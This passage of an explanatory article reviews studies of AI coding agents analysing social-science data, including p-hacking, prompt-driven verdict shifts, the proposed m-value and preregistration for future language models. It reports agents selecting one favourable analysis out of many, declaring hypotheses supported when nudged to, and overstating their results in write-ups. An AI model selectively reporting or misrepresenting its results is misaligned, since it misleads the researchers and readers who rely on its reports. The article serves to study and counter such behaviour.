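Another AI system, using OpenAI's GPT-5.4, reviewed each final analysis for errors serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. It passed 137 of the 160, or 86 per cent. An agent had first checked the analyses and repaired some of them, so the pass rate for the original versions may have been lower. People with doctoral-level training in statistics reviewed 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers for each, without knowing that agents had written them. At least two of the three reviewers passed 31 of the 40, or 78 per cent. The reviewers often disagreed, and on average each passed 69 per cent of the analyses they reviewed.

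These reviewers answered the question they were asked, which was whether the analysis was sound. They had no way to tell whether an agent had selected it. Suppose one agent plans a single model, runs it and gets a p-value of 0.01. Another agent runs 100 models and reports the same one with the same p-value. The two reports are identical, so no reviewer who sees only the report can pass one and fail the other. Yet the second is much weaker evidence. If there were no real effect and the 100 tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value of 0.01 or less would be

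1 − 0.99^100 = 63 per cent.

An agent's models overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 1 per cent.

A report may not even describe the chosen analysis fully. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) compared agents' code with their write-ups and found choices in the code that the write-ups left out.

### Agents that resisted ordinary pressure

Other studies have found agents harder to sway. In February 2026 Samuel Asher and colleagues published *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* To p-hack is to try analyses until one gives the desired result, and Codex is OpenAI's program for coding agents. According to Miao and colleagues' summary of the study, explicit prompting could make agents inflate their estimates, but ordinary prompts, or prompts that merely favoured one answer, caused only modest shifts.

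Bertran and colleagues found much the same in 4,946 runs with four models from 2025. They used the referee data, an American election survey and a trial of AI assistance for programmers. Describing the hypothesis as plausible instead of implausible made little difference, but asking agents to look for supporting results made a large difference. The share of runs in which agents declared the hypothesis supported was 34 percentage points higher on the election survey, and 66 points higher on the programming trial, when agents were most strongly encouraged to find support than when they were told that the hypothesis was implausible.

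Bertran's AI auditor read the complete record of each run, including the code and intermediate results. It rejected over half of the runs in which agents were told to seek support, and 21 to 23 per cent of the others. Rejecting these runs narrowed but did not eliminate the differences between the groups. Reviewers can therefore catch some selection if they see the whole process, though a researcher could search for a favourable result in one session and submit the record of a second, clean one.

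In June 2026, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues returned to the immigration question in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, using the newer models Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Giving the agents an anti-immigration outlook changed their methods but not their overall estimates or verdicts. When explicitly asked for supporting results, Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 90 per cent of runs, up from 10 per cent, although its estimates hardly changed. It had left out the rule for turning estimates into a verdict, such as a requirement that four of six estimates be negative and significant.

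| | Miao and colleagues | Bertran and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief in the prompt | One of two opposing outlooks, with a reminder every round | Hypothesis plausible or implausible | Anti-immigration outlook or none |
| Results compared | One model chosen from 100 | One main estimate per run | All the estimates from each run, and the verdict |
| Effect of belief alone | Opposing results | Modest shift | No shift in overall estimates or verdicts |
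| Effect of asking for support | Not tested | Many more "supported" verdicts | Many more "supported" verdicts from Claude Code |

Differences in study design explain some of the disagreement. Miao's agents had to search widely and then pick one result, so a slight preference had many chances to affect it. Miao also told them that different control variables "can change both the magnitude and the sign" of the result, and instructed them to recall their perspective at the start of every round. Alizadeh and colleagues looked at all the estimates together, which would not reveal a biased choice of one. They also compared one outlook with none, which should produce a smaller gap than comparing two opposing outlooks.

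In Miao's first round, before the agents had results to react to, beliefs made almost no difference, which fits the other studies well. But a long search cannot be the whole explanation, because Alizadeh's Claude Code agents fitted 53 models per run on average and their estimates did not drift towards the belief. The reminders may matter, or beliefs may affect newer AI models less. No study has yet changed these features one at a time. The gap remained when Miao and colleagues fixed the outcome and the immigration measure in advance, so it did not arise because their agents had more freedom in what to measure.

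Agents may also claim more than their results support. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents tried to invent a method for training AI models. The test compared their methods with a recent human method that the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, but both overstated their results in their write-ups. This fault differs from selecting one analysis out of many, and a reader who has the experimental results can correct it. The test covered only one human method, so it does not show how common the fault is.

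### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, which measures how unusual a reported result is by how many plausible analyses of the same data would give a result at least as extreme. A p-value, by contrast, measures how often chance alone would produce data that extreme under one fixed analysis.

Suppose 200 plausible analyses estimate how many marks a course adds to pupils' exam scores (the figures are invented).

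| Estimated effect, in marks | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of analyses | 10 | 40 | 60 | 50 | 30 | 7 | 3 |

A researcher reports a gain of 4 marks. Only 3 of the 200 analyses give a result that high, or 1.5 per cent. Like most p-values, the m-value allows for extreme results in either direction, so it doubles the smaller tail:

m = 2 × 3/200 = 0.03.

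A reported gain of 2 marks would have an m-value of 2 × 40/200, or 0.40. The analysis that gives 4 marks may have a tiny p-value and contain no error, but readers now know that few other analyses produce a similar result.

Miao and colleagues ran agents with pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral instructions to find the plausible analyses for the immigration question. They kept all 4,392 models that passed review, at a cost of about $100, and compared 897 analyses by the human teams with this collection. If the human analyses were typical of the collection, 5 per cent would have an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5 per cent did. Among statistically significant results, 40 per cent of the human analyses had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7 per cent of the agents' analyses.

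Miao and colleagues think this points to substantial selective reporting by the human teams. It may also mean that people and agents analyse data differently. About a fifth of the human analyses used types of model the agents had not tried, and an unusual method can give an unusual result without selective reporting.

The m-value assumes that the collection represents what competent analysts would do. Replacing Claude Code with Codex gave similar m-values, which is reassuring, though both may overlook the same problems. Balaji and colleagues object that Miao's agents varied their analyses in seven ways fixed beforehand, which could miss important choices and make the range of answers look too narrow. A result with a small m-value can still be correct, because if most agents overlook a serious source of bias, the few analyses that deal with it will look extreme.

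An author could game the m-value by adding agents whose instructions favour the reported result, so that the result no longer looks rare. A journal could prevent this by running the agents itself under a published procedure. It would be harder to stop an author from computing the m-values first and then reporting the most favourable result that passes. In the example, a reported gain of 3 marks has an m-value of 0.10.

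### Preregistering for a model not yet released

Researchers also use language models to produce data, for example by sorting thousands of texts into categories, and they can reword the prompt until the counts support the result they want. Ordinary preregistration offers little protection against this because it works best when the data do not exist yet, and anyone can run a released model in private before registering a plan.

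Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers develop their method on current models, then register the exact prompt, settings, statistical test and a rule for which future models are eligible. The researchers then run the study on the first eligible model released after registration. In the period Thomas and colleagues examined, the median wait would have been about ten days.

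Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, models classified 100 peer reviews as written by people or by AI. The reviews were from 2020, before AI-written reviews were a realistic possibility. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries and picked the day with fewer calories in each pair. The first and second days should have been picked equally often. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models. They counted a false finding if a model labelled at least 3 per cent of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day in at least 53 per cent of the pairs.

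| | False findings on one model | Not repeated on the next model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (74%) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (73%) |

They also followed their own procedure, registering the plan on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Six of the seven combinations that had given a false finding on the previous model did not give one on Grok 4.20.

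Chance may explain much of the result for the diaries. Someone who tossed a coin for each of 100 pairs would choose the second day at least 53 times in about 31 per cent of attempts, and such a lucky result usually disappears on a second try, even with the same model. Of the 184 usable results for the diaries, 44 (24 per cent) crossed the 53 per cent line. Combinations that had crossed it on one model did so on the next in 27 per cent of cases, so success on one model made success on the next only slightly more likely, as the procedure requires. But 27 per cent is still a high rate of false findings. To lower it, researchers would need a stricter threshold, such as the 59 per cent required by a conventional 5 per cent test.

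The procedure depends on new models responding differently from old ones. If a developer releases a minor update, the same misleading prompt may work again. When Thomas and colleagues considered one company's models at a time, the procedure still stopped at least half of the false findings, but some of these comparisons included very few cases. The procedure also depends on nobody being able to try the new model early, but the developer's staff and outside testers can.

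If the rule about eligible models were vague, researchers could reject the first model and wait for one that gave the result they wanted. They could also register many plans in private and publish only the one that worked. If five independent plans each had a 27 per cent chance of giving a false finding, the chance of at least one false finding would be 1 − 0.73^5, or about 79 per cent. Some registries make this practice harder to hide by blocking near-duplicate plans or making every plan public after a set period.

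The agents in Miao's experiment wrote ordinary statistical programs to analyse an existing survey. Such a program gives the same answer whichever model runs it, so waiting for a new model would not have stopped the selection.
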